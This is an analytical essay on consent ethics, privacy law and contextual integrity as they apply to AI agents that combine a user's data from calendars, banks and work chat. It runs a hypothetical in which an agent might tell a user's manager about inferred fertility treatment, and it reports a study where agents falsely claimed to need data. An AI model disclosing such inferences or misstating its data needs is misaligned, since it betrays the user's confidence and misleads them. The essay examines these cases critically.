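# Consent for an AI agent to combine a user's data across services

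## How an agent comes to hold data from several services

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes steps and uses tools on a person's behalf. People connect agents to services that hold their data, such as email, calendars, bank accounts, health apps and work chat. They authorise each service separately, but the agent can then combine their data, which means using data from two or more services in one inference, message or action. Many combinations are what the person wanted the agent for, but others join facts that the person had kept apart and never thought of as connected. Whether the person consented to those is a question for consent ethics, privacy theory and data-protection law.

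Mithun MK explains in *Your AI agent will run your errands* that a chatbot answers questions, while an agent reads email, fills shopping carts and books tables. He interviewed Danny John Kurian, an IT consultant in Bengaluru who runs an open-source agent called OpenClaw at home. One module summarises Kurian's Gmail, another vacuums chosen rooms, and he is building one to track the expiry dates of his groceries. For people who don't want to build their own, Google lets its Gemini assistant draw on "Connected Apps", OpenAI includes always-on assistants called dots in its ChatGPT subscriptions, and Meta has an agent called Muse.

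These products have much the same parts, which New America's policy brief *AI Agents and Memory* describes for lawmakers. A language model interprets and writes text. An orchestrator plans the task and picks the next tool. Credentials give the agent access to outside services, and memory carries information from one session to the next.

### One request, step by step

Ana, a hypothetical user, has connected an agent to her calendar, her bank and her work chat. She asks it to write to her manager and move a Thursday meeting. Her calendar shows a visit every Thursday to a clinic, listed only by its street address, and her bank account shows payments to a fertility clinic.

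Before she could make this request, Ana had to set up three connectors, the links through which an agent reads from or acts in a service. The usual method is OAuth, a standard for giving outside software access to an account without sharing the password. OpenAI cites OAuth permissions as part of its connectors' security in its *App Security Whitepaper*. Ana picked the calendar in the agent's settings, and the agent's provider sent her to the calendar company's login page. After she signed in, the calendar company showed her the permissions the provider wanted, called scopes. When she accepted, it issued a token, a string of characters that the provider stores and attaches to every later request to the calendar. She then did the same for the work chat and the bank, each with a different company and a different list of scopes.

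The agent also needs a common way to call all these services. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard from Anthropic that New America compares to USB-C because one kind of plug fits many devices. A service runs an MCP server that offers tools, each with a name, a description and a list of inputs. The agent can look up the available tools and call the ones it needs for the task. OpenAI lets users connect custom MCP servers to ChatGPT.

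The language model reads Ana's request together with descriptions of the tools she has connected, then produces a call to the calendar tool for Thursday's events. The calendar company checks the token, finds that its scopes allow reading, and returns the events as text. The agent's software adds that text to the context window, which is the text the model reads before it produces each step. A call to the chat tool adds the manager's name and some recent messages. The bank records can be added in the same way, or they may already be there because Ana asked about her spending earlier in the conversation.

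The clinic's address and the payments are now a few lines apart in one working text. The calendar company and the bank each checked one token against one set of scopes, and both checks passed. Neither company has seen the other's records, and neither has a check where the records are combined, because that happens on the provider's side.

Permission scopes limit what an agent may open or change, but not what it does with the data it reads. New America complains that MCP makes users choose between sweeping access and none. ChatGPT's link to Google has finer scopes. OpenAI explains that previewing a Google Drive file requires permission to read, while changing it requires permission to write. Even with these finer scopes, permission to read calendar events is the same whether the agent uses them to find a free hour or to guess at an illness.

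The journalist Karandeep Singh went through the same sequence when he connected four Gmail accounts to ChatGPT and had to authorise Gmail, Calendar, Contacts and Drive one after another. *I connected multiple Gmail accounts to ChatGPT* (Singh, 2026) describes a single morning briefing that covers all four inboxes, their calendars and a task-management app. The inboxes hold a quarrel over badly installed furniture, story deadlines, proposals for a separate business and, the week before he wrote, a visa approval he was waiting for. Singh is delighted with the briefing, and prefers ChatGPT to Gemini because Gemini could search only the inbox he was active in. This is one enthusiastic account, but it shows why a rule against all combination would defeat the product's purpose.

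### Browsers and memory

An agent that controls a browser can reach an account without a connector. A ChatGPT dot has a browser that runs on OpenAI's computers, and since 2 December 2026 it has been able to sign in to supported websites with the user's saved logins, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). The user approves the login once, and the dot stays signed in until the session expires. No list of scopes limits what the dot may read, so its browser displays whatever the website would show the user. OpenAI does require the user to take over for the most sensitive actions, such as transferring money.

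An agent with memory can save selected facts that arrive by any of these routes and read them back in later sessions. New America describes a user who asks an assistant to find a physical therapist. Later, when the user is applying for disability accommodations, the agent draws on that request to recommend insurance coverage without being told to. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a new dot starts with context from ChatGPT's memory. The agent could therefore handle the Thursday request using a note about Ana's payments that it saved months before, without querying the bank.

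### Five acts

An agent "using" someone's data can mean at least five different acts, and Ana could sensibly permit some of them and refuse the rest.

Access is the standing ability to open an account. The agent has access to Ana's bank account as long as a valid token exists, even if it never reads the account. Retrieval is a particular reading, such as fetching Thursday's events into the context window. Combination is using data from two services together, for example by matching the clinic's address with the payments to infer why Thursdays are difficult. Disclosure is passing information to someone else. Retention is the provider keeping the material after the task ends. The provider may also train later models on it.

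The agent could combine Ana's data without disclosing any of it. For example, it could work out that treatment takes up her Thursdays and offer the manager Friday without giving a reason. It could also disclose data without combining it, by pasting the calendar entry, including the address, into the chat.

Disclosure is the hardest of the five for a user to see, because the recipient need not be a person. ChatGPT can use information from connected apps to inform its web searches, according to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*. If Ana's agent looked up the clinic's address to estimate her travelling time, a search or map company would receive that address before her manager received anything. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* says that connected apps may also receive relevant parts of the conversation and, when permitted, existing memories. In OpenAI's harmless example,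 the design service Canva uses a memory that the user has a dog-walking business to design a suitable flyer. New America imagines a case closer to Ana's, in which an agent infers information about a user's health from a calendar entry and passes it to an unrelated tool.

ChatGPT's settings separate some of these acts. Disconnecting an app ends access through that connection. App permissions determine when ChatGPT must ask before it reads or acts, but OpenAI says they don't change the underlying access. Memory, data retention and model training have separate controls. None of these settings controls whether ChatGPT combines data from different services. The closest option may be Custom Rules, which OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes as a way to set preferences about how a dot acts, but a user would have to think of the troublesome combination before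 writing a rule against it.

### For the user's task or for the provider

An agent that reads Ana's calendar and chat messages together to move a meeting is combining her data to do a task for her. A provider that joins the same records to build a profile, improve its services or train a model is doing so for its own purposes, even if Ana later benefits from a better product. The same text can be used for both, and a user who welcomes the agent's help with a task has not obviously agreed to the provider's other uses.

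Under the terms in *About personalization with Connected Apps*, Google uses data from connected apps to personalise Gemini with "insights about you, your relationships, and people in your world", to do things for the user, and to improve its services for everyone, including by training generative models. The apps include Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, YouTube, Maps and Wallet. Wallet data can include payment methods and information from financial accounts linked through services such as Plaid. Google warns that the data may concern health, race and religion, and that Gemini will also have access to any data the connected apps acquire in future.

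According to the page, Google infers the user's interests, relationships to the people in the pictures and past locations from Google Photos, depending on the user's settings. It does this partly by associating the user's face with locations and timestamps, and nobody has to request a task first. In July 2026, Google also began connecting Calendar to its AI search mode so that answers could take the user's schedule into account, as Southern (2026) reported in *Google Brings Calendar To Personal Intelligence In AI Mode*.

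Google does not train generative models directly on a user's Gmail inbox, calendar, Wallet or photo library. If the Keep Activity setting is on, however, it does train on the summaries, excerpts and inferences that Gemini produces from them while answering, and it acknowledges that the "summary" of a short email may be the email itself. A statement that Ana visits a fertility clinic on Thursdays would appear in neither her calendar nor her bank records, but if Gemini inferred it from the two, Google could train on it while the setting is on.

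On personal plans, OpenAI may train on information from connected apps if the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. By default, it does not train on business customers' data. The terms for connected Google apps are stricter. Even with the setting on, OpenAI does not train its generalised models on data from these apps, or on anything derived from it, unless the user submits the conversation as feedback, pastes or uploads the material by hand, or ChatGPT includes it in a response. The last exception is broad, because a useful answer about a calendar will usually repeat part of it, but it does not apply when the setting is off. Xcelcor found in OpenAI's help pages that, for dots, the same setting covers both connected-app data and the actions the dot takes.

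Improvement can also involve people reading the text. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, based on leaked internal documents, that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that the chats could include sensitive personal information. Google's terms also allow human review of data from connected apps. When OpenAI released an earlier ChatGPT agent, Privacy International, a campaigning charity, objected to the training default. It argued in *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* that training should require every user to opt in, and worried that such tools would generate new datasets about people, with their own risks.

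An agent may keep data from a service after the user disconnects it. If Ana disconnects her bank, for example, her clinic payments could still appear in the agent's answers a month later. Google does not delete anything from the record of Gemini activity when a user disconnects an app, and data that a user deletes inside a connected app may continue to affect Gemini for days. OpenAI keeps existing chats and saved memories after a disconnection. Users have even less control over a dot, because they cannot currently view or delete its individual memories, and turning off ChatGPT's Memory stops further sharing but does not erase what the dot already holds.

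Some combinations fit neither heading neatly, because they serve the user without answering any request. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* promotes this ability by describing a dot that notices a television the user bought a few weeks ago now selling for $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. The dot has to compare a record of the purchase with a current price before the user approves anything. Few buyers would mind, but the same practice of looking across records for something useful would lead a dot to compare Ana's Thursdays with her payments even when there was no meeting to move. The records could come from many services, since OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of its launch announcement, puts the number of apps a dot can connect to at more than 4,000.

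### The message to Ana's manager

Ana's agent has her calendar, payments and chat in its context window when it drafts the message. It could ask only to move the meeting to Friday, or it could try to make the request more persuasive by adding that Ana has appointments at a fertility clinic on Thursdays. The agent had permission to read the data used in both drafts, and the chat connector would send either one.

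Ana gave the agent access to her calendar, presumably to manage her time, and to her bank account, presumably to keep track of her money. She gave it access to her work chat so that it could write to colleagues. No one asked her about using the three together. Does agreeing to let an agent use data in one service imply agreeing to let it combine that data with another service's data and reveal it to another person?

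## What a user agrees to by connecting a service

When a person consents to an act that would otherwise wrong them, the act becomes permissible. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd called this effect "moral magic", and *Murky Consent* (Solove, 2024) repeats some of her examples, in which consent turns a trespass into a dinner party and a theft into a gift. In the encyclopedia article *Consent*, the philosopher Tom Dougherty explains that consent of this kind releases other people from duties. When Ana connects her bank account to her agent, she releases the company that runs the agent, at least in part, from its duty not to read her bank statements.

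The scope of a user's consent is the range of actions she permits by consenting, as Dougherty (2021) defines it in *The Scope of Consent*. Bromwich (2023), reviewing the book under the same title, gives the example of someone who borrows a friend's new car and may run errands in it but may not enter it in a demolition derby. The owner keeps her right to the car throughout. Consent makes an exception to a right for certain people and certain kinds of act, as Manson (2018) explains in a chapter also called *The Scope of Consent*. A patient who agrees to surgery on an ear has not agreed to surgery on a leg.

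### Kinds of consent

A person gives express consent in words or by a deliberate sign, such as pressing a button marked "Accept". A person gives implied consent through conduct whose meaning is clear in the circumstances, as a patient does by rolling up a sleeve for a nurse holding a syringe. With presumed consent, the person has conveyed nothing, and others act on a guess about what that person would say, as surgeons do when they operate on an unconscious patient. Broad consent permits a whole class of acts, and the person giving it does not know which of them will take place. "Broad" describes only how much a person permits, so broad consent can be express or implied.

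US privacy law often stretches the idea of implied consent. Under "notice and choice," a company posts a privacy policy and treats people as consenting if they keep using the service or don't opt out. Solove objects that inaction doesn't show agreement. European law requires consent to be specific, informed, and given through an affirmative act.

Ana expressly consented to connecting her calendar when she pressed "Accept". When she asked the agent to move a meeting, she gave implied consent for it to check her calendar for another time. If the agent tells her manager about the clinic because most people would rather give a good excuse than none, it is relying on presumed consent, which is only a guess that she would agree.

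A working token shows only that someone in control of the account accepted a list of scopes. If Ana's partner picked up her unlocked phone and connected her calendar to an agent, the token would work without her consent. An agent might also have Ana's consent but no access, for example if she asks for her bank balance after the token has expired.

Software updates can create the same gap between authorisation and consent. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a productivity assistant whose user has agreed only to let it search the web and open files. Six months later, the platform adds one tool that sends email and another that tracks the user's behaviour. The agent can call both immediately, without new consent, unless the software checks new tools against a record of what the user accepted.

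An account holder can also give an agent access to other people's data without having the power to consent for them. An employee who connects a shared Slack workspace lets the agent process colleagues' messages, schedules and working relationships. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) calls this asymmetric consent. Manson argues that a person can usually release others only from duties owed to that person. The employee's consent therefore cannot waive whatever the provider owes those colleagues.

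*ComBodied Agents* (2026) recommends that consent specify what an agent may sense, remember, infer, share, recommend and execute. The scopes Ana accepted do not record whether she minds the agent making inferences about her health.

### What fixes the scope

In *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, Woodard imagines letting a friend stay in her summer home and asks whether the friend may bring a partner or a dog. Dougherty compares three ways to answer, based on what the owner intended, what she communicated, or what the evidence supports.

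If the owner's intention sets the scope of her consent, the dog may come only if she intended to permit it. This gives her the most control. As Dougherty explains in the chapter *The Permissive Intention Principle*, control over whether one consents is worth little without control over what one consents to. Alexander, Hurd and Westen, in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, hold that consent is simply an attitude and can change what others may do even if nobody hears of it.

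Dougherty used to think that intention fixed the scope of consent, but now rejects this because of cases in which the person consenting is mistaken. Suppose the owner says "Please, bring your dog!" while picturing a golden retriever, but the friend has a Labrador. The owner intended to admit only a retriever, yet the friend seems to have permission to bring the Labrador. Bromwich describes a car owner who offers to lend her car only because she wrongly believes that it won't start. She doesn't intend anyone to drive it, but a friend who takes her at her word does have permission. Woodard thinks defenders of the intention view can naturally reply that there was no consent in such cases and that the friend is merely blameless for thinking there was.

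A second possibility is that consent covers only what the giver gets the receiver to understand. This fits the idea that consent is a way to control what other people do, since a permission can't guide people who don't know about it. It also implies that a note telling a friend "you can borrow my car" permits nothing until the friend reads it. Dougherty finds that implausible. Bromwich thinks it may be right because, if the note has slipped behind a shelf, the friend has no good reason to believe the car is available and could not justify taking it.

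Dougherty's own answer relies on evidence. Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, quotes the principle in full. An act falls within the scope of someone's consent at a given time if and only if:

1. the person has consented and has not withdrawn the consent;
2. the available reliable evidence sufficiently supports the interpretation that they intended it to cover the act; and
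3. the "enhanced" evidence, which the receiver would have after making the inquiries they ought to make, also supports that interpretation.

Evidence counts as reliable if both the giver and the receiver of consent must reasonably accept that it bears on what the consent meant. It can include conventions, earlier conversations and what the receiver knows about the giver. The receiver needs more evidence when a misunderstanding would do more damage. Dougherty cares about evidence because people use consent to justify themselves to each other. A guest who brings a dog should be able to point to something the property's owner must accept as a reason for thinking dogs were welcome.

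Ichikawa objects that Dougherty's principle turns a duty to check into part of the consent itself. In one of Dougherty's examples, a patient agrees to a procedure in faltering English, and the doctor cannot be sure that the patient meant to permit a biopsy. On Dougherty's principle, the patient's consent does not yet cover the biopsy. If the doctor then becomes sure by learning more about how the patient speaks, the consent does cover it, although the patient has done nothing further. Ichikawa prefers to say that the patient had consented to the biopsy all along, and that a doctor who performed it without checking would be careless but would not have committed an assault. Woodard and Bromwich make the more practical objection that the principle depends on judgements about what is reasonable and gives little guidance when people disagree about that.

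Ichikawa's objection seems right about the biopsy, but it makes little difference to how an agent should be designed. A doubtful permission may be no permission, or it may be a real one that the agent has a duty to verify. In either case, the agent should not act on it without checking if it is able to check.

### The argument that connecting is consenting

Someone who thinks that Ana has already agreed to the combination could argue as follows:

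1. Ana connected her calendar and her bank account.
2. Connecting a service permits the agent to use it for her tasks.
3. Using both services for a task is only using each of them.
4. So the agent may use them together for her tasks.

The argument is appealing because people already treat human helpers this way. A trusted secretary who kept Ana's diary, paid her bills and wrote to her colleagues would stop booking meetings on Thursdays after noticing her Thursday appointments and the clinic's invoices. Ana would probably be grateful. She wouldn't complain that she had handed over the diary and the invoices for different reasons. If the secretary asked permission every time two facts seemed connected, Ana would soon do the work herself.

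The law gives human agents similar latitude. *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), from an influential summary of US law, defines agency as a relationship in which one person, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. Open Casebook's *Actual Authority* explains that an agent has authority for an act if the principal's words or conduct lead the agent to reasonably believe that the principal wants it done. Section 2.02 of the Restatement extends this to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them. Open Casebook gives the example of a mechanic whose job is to repair a car's brakes, who doesn't need separate permission to use a half-inch socket but isn't authorized to open a laboratory for new braking technology.

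These rules govern relationships between persons, so they apply to Ana's software only by analogy. The analogy is strong, though, because she also gives her agent an objective and lets it choose the steps. If finding a new meeting time requires both her calendar and her chat messages, she has implicitly authorised the agent to read them together.

Combined data are also useful. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) argues that each platform has data on only a fragment of a person's life, while the person is present on all of them and offline. An agent on the user's side can therefore join data that no single platform holds, and the paper predicts that fuller data will produce better personalisation with the same language model. Users who connect several services presumably want some of this benefit, and some products, such as Singh's briefing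 from four inboxes, have little point without combined data.

### Whether connecting was consent at all

The argument assumes that the two connections were acts of consent. A signature can lack moral force, as Manson illustrates with a man who signs away his motorbike under threat of death. Nobody threatened Ana, but she may not have understood what she accepted. In October 2026, Kochar and colleagues audited 30 AI products from 18 companies and found 788 settings and actions that could stop or limit something the product did. The companies documented the default state of only 40% of them. Even a user who read every help page would often not know what the agent was doing by default.

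People also tend to accept an agent's account of what it needs. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), participants judged which data an agent required to answer a query and then decided what to share. When the agent wrongly presented unnecessary data as necessary, participants shared the data 78.2% of the time. Some may have been willing to share it anyway, so the figure does not show that most of these permissions were mistakes, but it makes a click weaker evidence that the user made a considered decision.

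Ana knew she was connecting a bank account to software that would read it, and she wanted help with her money. Her consent to that use is about as good as most everyday consent. Doubts about how well she understood the screen are a reason to interpret that consent narrowly rather than dismiss it.

### Which tasks the connection covers

The claim that connecting a service permits its use "for her tasks" is ambiguous. "Her tasks" could mean the tasks for which Ana connected the service, any task she later sets, or anything the agent thinks would help her. The argument depends on one of the two wider readings, because Ana connected her bank to keep track of her money, not to arrange meetings.

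There is some evidence against treating a connected service as permission to use its data for every purpose. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a study by Wu and colleagues, who asked 203 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant in 2049. For each request, participants said whether the assistant could share a type of data with a particular app, on a scale from "always" to "never". The same person would approve sharing a type of data, such as location, for one app or purpose and refuse it for another. The assistant was imaginary, and people may be more relaxed with a real one that saves them time. Still, if people limit permission to particular purposes when asked, connecting a service is poor evidence that they agree to all of them.

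Kochar and colleagues propose that when a user asks for a task, they implicitly allow any use of their data that the task needs. Any further use, such as inferring the user's attributes for personalised recommendations or training a model, needs an explicit choice. This rule still lets an agent combine a great deal of data across services. If Ana asks whether she can afford a week in Lisbon in May, the agent needs her bank balance and her calendar, so she has no reason to object when it reads both.

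Moving the Thursday meeting needs much less information. The agent has to know that Ana is busy on Thursday, when she is free, and how to reach her manager. It can get all of this from her calendar and chat, without her bank records. Under the Restatement, whether an act is "incidental" to the principal's objective depends on what the agent reasonably understands of the principal's aims, and Ana's surely include keeping her job and her privacy as well as moving a meeting. Mentioning the clinic is therefore hard to justify as incidental, even if a good excuse would make her manager more likely to agree.

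The secretary comparison supports the same conclusion once the secretary has to write the message. A good secretary who had worked out why Ana was away on Thursdays would ask for Friday and keep the reason private. Employers trust secretaries with information they could piece together because they expect that discretion, and many still keep their personal bank statements out of the office. A secretary also works for the person whose diary they keep, whereas the company running Ana's agent may have its own uses for what it learns, as Google and OpenAI do. The comparison does not support those uses.

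The usefulness of combined data gives Ana a reason to consent, but it doesn't show that she has consented. The benefit may not require detailed data either. In *Puda*, Maeda, Asai and colleagues (2026) gave a travel-planning agent different amounts of information from people's browsing across services. Broad categories of interest produced 97.2% of the personalisation that a detailed browsing history did. However, a language model scored the personalisation, and holiday planning is an easy case for broad categories. Reconciling bank accounts would need exact figures, but many errands need as little detail as planning a holiday. An agent rescheduling a meeting, for example, needs to know only that Thursday is taken.

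### Whether permissions add up

The remaining premise is that using services A and B together is no more than using each of them. If that were true, permission to use A and permission to use B would always amount to permission to use them together.

A person can permit two uses of their information separately without permitting them together. For example, a woman lets a local magazine publish her photograph in a feature about the town's gardeners. Later, she lets it publish an essay about her divorce, without her name. The editor prints the essay beside the photograph. The magazine had her permission to print each item, but it has wronged her, because readers now know whose divorce it was. In deontic logic, which formalises permission and obligation, P(a) and P(b) do not entail P(a ∧ b).

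A defender of the argument could answer that the editor broke a condition attached to the essay. The woman agreed to anonymous publication, so the editor never had permission to print the essay in a way that identified her. This is a fair description of the case, and the principle that permissions add up can be kept by adding that every condition on each permission must still hold when the two are used together. But checking this requires examining the combination, so the revised principle no longer supports the original argument, which was supposed to make that unnecessary.

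Manson notes that any act can be described in countless ways, most of which make no difference to consent. A patient who lets a clinician take blood does not need to know that the syringe was made in Scotland, because using a Scottish syringe does not in itself require permission. The patient does need to know that the clinician will puncture their skin, because doing that without consent would violate a right. Manson concludes that the scope of consent depends on the consenter's intentions and on the background norms that determine which kinds of act need consent.

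Many combinations resemble the Scottish syringe. If Ana lends a neighbour her ladder and her paint, the neighbour may stand on the ladder to paint, and Ana has no separate right against the two being used together. Similarly, an agent that reads her flight confirmation and her calendar together to warn of a clash needs no permission beyond permission to read them. But telling an employer about a person's fertility treatment is a different kind of act from reading a calendar or a bank statement, and it needs its own permission. The premise therefore fails as a general rule, though it gives the right answer for many ordinary errands.

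People can also add conditions that nobody would expect. Manson imagines a patient with a phobia of Scottish things who tells the clinician not to use a Scottish syringe, which makes the syringe's origin matter. If the patient says nothing and the clinician uses one, theorists who treat consent as a mental state think the clinician does wrong, perhaps blamelessly, while theorists who require an outward act think the clinician does no wrong. A user with an unusual objection to some harmless combination of data is in a similar position, and has to mention it if consent depends on outward acts. It would be odd to ask the same of Ana, because people ordinarily don't want their manager to hear about their fertility treatment.

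### Consent to uses that nobody foresaw

A broader objection, which applies to every combination, is that users cannot consent in advance because nobody knows what the combinations will be. The blog post *Solove Paper on Privacy Self-Management vs. Paternalism* reproduces an abstract in which Solove criticises "privacy self-management", the policy of leaving people to protect themselves through their own choices. He argues that too many companies hold data for anyone to manage them all, and that a person cannot judge whether revealing one item will later cause harm in combination with others.

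In *Murky Consent*, Solove writes that after more than twenty-five years of studying privacy, he cannot confidently decide whether to buy a smart doorbell or share information about his life on Facebook. To make an informed decision, he would need to know, among many other things, how each company combines data and what its algorithms infer.

Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, argue that better privacy notices would not make consent informed. The value of large collections of data lies in uses that companies have yet to discover, so no company can describe them when it asks for consent. A notice detailed enough to explain the practices would confuse even sophisticated readers.

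Agents make it harder in some respects to foresee how data will be used. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, which reports a three-day discussion of agents' risks among thirty experts, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) warn that most consent mechanisms are designed for one decision about one service and one purpose, whereas an agent may take many steps and retry when they fail. An agent booking a restaurant might give the user's address to one provider, fail to get a table and move on to another, but the first provider would still have the address. Information that an agent stores may also later be combined in ways nobody foresaw.

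People in medicine and research validly consent to acts they cannot foresee in detail. Biobank donors, for example, agree when they give blood or tissue that it may be stored for studies scientists have not yet designed. Manson considers this ordinary because all consent is broad to some degree. A person who lends a camera doesn't know what pictures the borrower will take. Such consent still has limits. A customer who asks for five red apples lets the grocer choose which five, but has not asked for green ones. Similarly, a biobank donor permits many kinds of research without permitting the biobank to sell the data or give it to the police or insurers.

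The reply refutes the claim that consent requires knowledge of every later use. Ana can validly let an agent use her calendar and messages to arrange meetings without foreseeing each meeting. It doesn't follow that she can validly permit "any use of anything I connect", or that connecting three services shows that she wants to. Manson distinguishes consent in general from informed consent, the medical doctrine under which clinicians must provide specific information and patients must decide based on it. He leaves open how broad informed consent can be.

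Barocas and Nissenbaum also point out that by the time a patient or research volunteer signs a consent form, other experts and an ethics board have already judged that the likely benefit justifies the risk. The signature is one safeguard among several. Uses of personal data usually get no such review, and once a person clicks "Accept", almost any practice becomes permissible. No board reviews how Ana's agent combines her data. Her requests do limit what it combines, so she is in a better position than people whose data a company mines for its own purposes, the case that most concerned Barocas and Nissenbaum. But her requests protect her only if the agent treats them as a limit.

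Solove calls most privacy consent "murky". He would keep consent but thinks it should grant only a restricted licence to use data. An organisation relying on it would have a duty to obtain it appropriately, respect people's reasonable expectations, be loyal to them and avoid unreasonable risks. If a user connected her bank account, this licence would let the agent answer questions about money and help with tasks that depend on it. It would not let the agent volunteer a medical inference to her employer, because that would go against her expectations and interests.

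### Ana's consent under each account

One message from Ana's agent could ask her manager to move the meeting to Friday, and another could also mention that she visits a fertility clinic on Thursdays. If Ana's intention determines the scope of her consent, the second message falls outside it. She may have intended to let the agent help with her life in general, and a general intention can cover acts she never pictured. But on Manson's account, she must intend to make an exception for the kind of act that would otherwise wrong her. Nothing suggests she was thinking about disclosing medical treatment when she connected a bank account to track her spending.

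The communication account gives the same result, since neither pressing "Accept" nor asking to move a meeting conveys permission to discuss her health. The account is less clear about who has to understand her. The provider receives her acceptance through a settings page that its employees may never look at, and a language model interprets her request. Philosophers developed the account for two people in conversation, so it needs some adjustment to fit a company that uses software to receive and interpret what users communicate.

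Dougherty's principle depends on what the evidence supports. The agent has plenty of evidence, and it comes nowhere near supporting the longer message. Ana's calendar lists the clinic only by street address, which suggests that she would rather not have its name on a screen. If her chat history with the manager never mentions treatment, that is evidence too. People commonly keep such matters from their employers, and the manager cannot unlearn the information afterwards. The agent ought to inquire, and it could easily do so by asking Ana one short question.

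How long ago the user gave permission also matters. Manson asks whether a person who agrees to a kiss has agreed to one after a bike ride, or after twenty years. Suppose Ana connected her bank in January and began treatment in June. The token is valid in both months, but when she connected the bank, her payments were for groceries and rent, not treatment. Dougherty's principle applies at the time of the act, and the Restatement's test is what the agent reasonably understands when it decides how to act. Under either one, the agent cannot assume that Ana's permission in January settles what she wants in June.

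The accounts can give different answers when the facts change. Suppose that, while setting up the agent, Ana wrote "use anything you have to sort out my schedule" but was thinking only of her calendar and email. If her intention determines what she consented to, the bank records are still off limits for scheduling, but if the evidence determines it, her words probably let the agent read them, much as the friend could bring the Labrador. Her words still would not let the agent tell her manager about the clinic, because sorting out a schedule doesn't require that and the stakes are high. Or suppose that Ana has already told her manager everything over lunch and would be glad for the agent to mention it. Those who think consent is an attitude could say that she has consented. But the agent doesn't know about the lunch, so on Dougherty's view the disclosure falls outside her consent, and Ichikawa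 would call it reckless even if she had consented.

The shorter message is more difficult. The agent might match the address with the payments, infer that Ana is having treatment that will last for weeks, and offer her manager Fridays for the rest of the month without giving a reason. A secretary might do the same, and Ana might be pleased. She might also be disturbed to learn that the software had worked it out. Whether the agent needed her consent depends on whether inferring a person's medical treatment without permission wrongs them, even if the agent tells nobody. Theories of the scope of consent assume a list of acts that require permission, and that list has to come from existing norms about what a bank, a clinic, an employer and an assistant may know about her.

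## Contextual integrity: whether information still flows as its setting requires

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed the theory of contextual integrity to explain why people object to surveillance in public places. Older accounts of privacy could not easily explain what is wrong with a street camera, because it does not intrude on anyone's home or collect anything secret. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) argued that each social setting has norms about which information people may gather there and how they may pass it on, and that surveillance can break those norms even in a street.

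Contextual integrity defines privacy as "a right to appropriate flow of personal information", rather than as secrecy or control (Nissenbaum, *Privacy in Context*, 2010, quoted in Bit by Bit's *Privacy*). Many people would not mind if their doctor shared their health records with another doctor, but would object if the doctor sold the same records to a marketing company. The records are equally sensitive in both cases, so sensitivity alone can't explain the difference.

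### Contexts, norms and the five parameters

A context is a sphere of social life, such as healthcare, education or work. According to *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2024), it consists of purposes, roles, kinds of information, norms and transmission principles. Roles in healthcare include patient, nurse and insurer. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) warns against thinking of a context as a place. A patient who emails her doctor from a beach is still in the context of healthcare. Nissenbaum also says her earlier work put too little weight on purposes, which she now considers the essence of a context.

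The 2004 article described two kinds of norm, which Shmatikov summarises for students in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*. Norms of appropriateness determine which types of information suit a context, and norms of distribution determine how information may pass from one party to another. In the later version, a complete norm specifies five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information passes, such as in confidence, with the subject's consent, because a law requires it, or for money.

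The first three parameters are roles, so knowing who someone is may not be enough. In an example from *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026), two shoppers are comparing laptops and one asks for the other's home address. The other shopper should withhold it, even if the person asking works for a courier firm, because that person isn't arranging a delivery. When the delivery team asks for the address after checkout, the shopper should give it.

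### Ana's flows

Ana had at least three relationships with norms of their own before she had an agent.

| Flow | Sender | Recipient | Subject | Information type | Transmission principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient to clinic | Ana, as a patient | Doctors and nurses | Ana | Symptoms and medical history | In medical confidence, for her treatment |
| Customer to bank | Ana, as a customer | The bank | Ana | Payee, amount and date | In confidence, as needed to make payments |
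| Employee to manager | Ana, as an employee | Her manager | Ana | When she can meet | Volunteered, to arrange work |

Changing one entry at a time shows which changes break a norm. Sending the details of Ana's clinic payment to her manager instead of her bank breaks a norm, because managers have no part in paying their employees' bills. The same details can go to the firm that processes the bank's card payments, because it helps carry out the payment. If Ana tells the clinic about her partner's medical history instead of her own, the subject of the information changes but no norm is broken, because a fertility clinic needs to know about both partners. Passing on a colleague's medical history would break a norm by betraying the colleague.

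Suppose Ana tells her manager that she is having fertility treatment. The information type in the last row has changed, but she has broken no norm, because employees may choose to confide in their managers. If the clinic's receptionist tells the manager instead, the sender has changed, and the receptionist has broken medical confidentiality. If Ana tells the manager only because the manager demands an explanation, the transmission principle has changed from volunteering to compulsion, which many workplaces would consider improper.

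The agent's longer message, which mentions the clinic, would look to the manager as if Ana were confiding in them. It would come from her account and say something true about her. The manager couldn't tell that Ana hadn't chosen to share it, and might reply with sympathy.

### Judging a flow that breaks a norm

Nissenbaum treats a flow that breaks an established norm as a prima facie violation, meaning it is wrong unless there is a good enough reason for it. The evaluator then compares the new practice with the old norm on three grounds: the interests of the people affected, ethical and political values such as fairness and autonomy, and the purposes of the context.

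Her main example of the third ground is medical confidentiality. Nissenbaum thinks that simply weighing employers' and marketers' interest in health records against patients' interest in keeping them private leaves out what healthcare is for. Patients who fear that their records will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers their own health and other people's. The purposes of healthcare can also count against a patient's wishes, for example when a doctor reports an infectious disease to public health officials.

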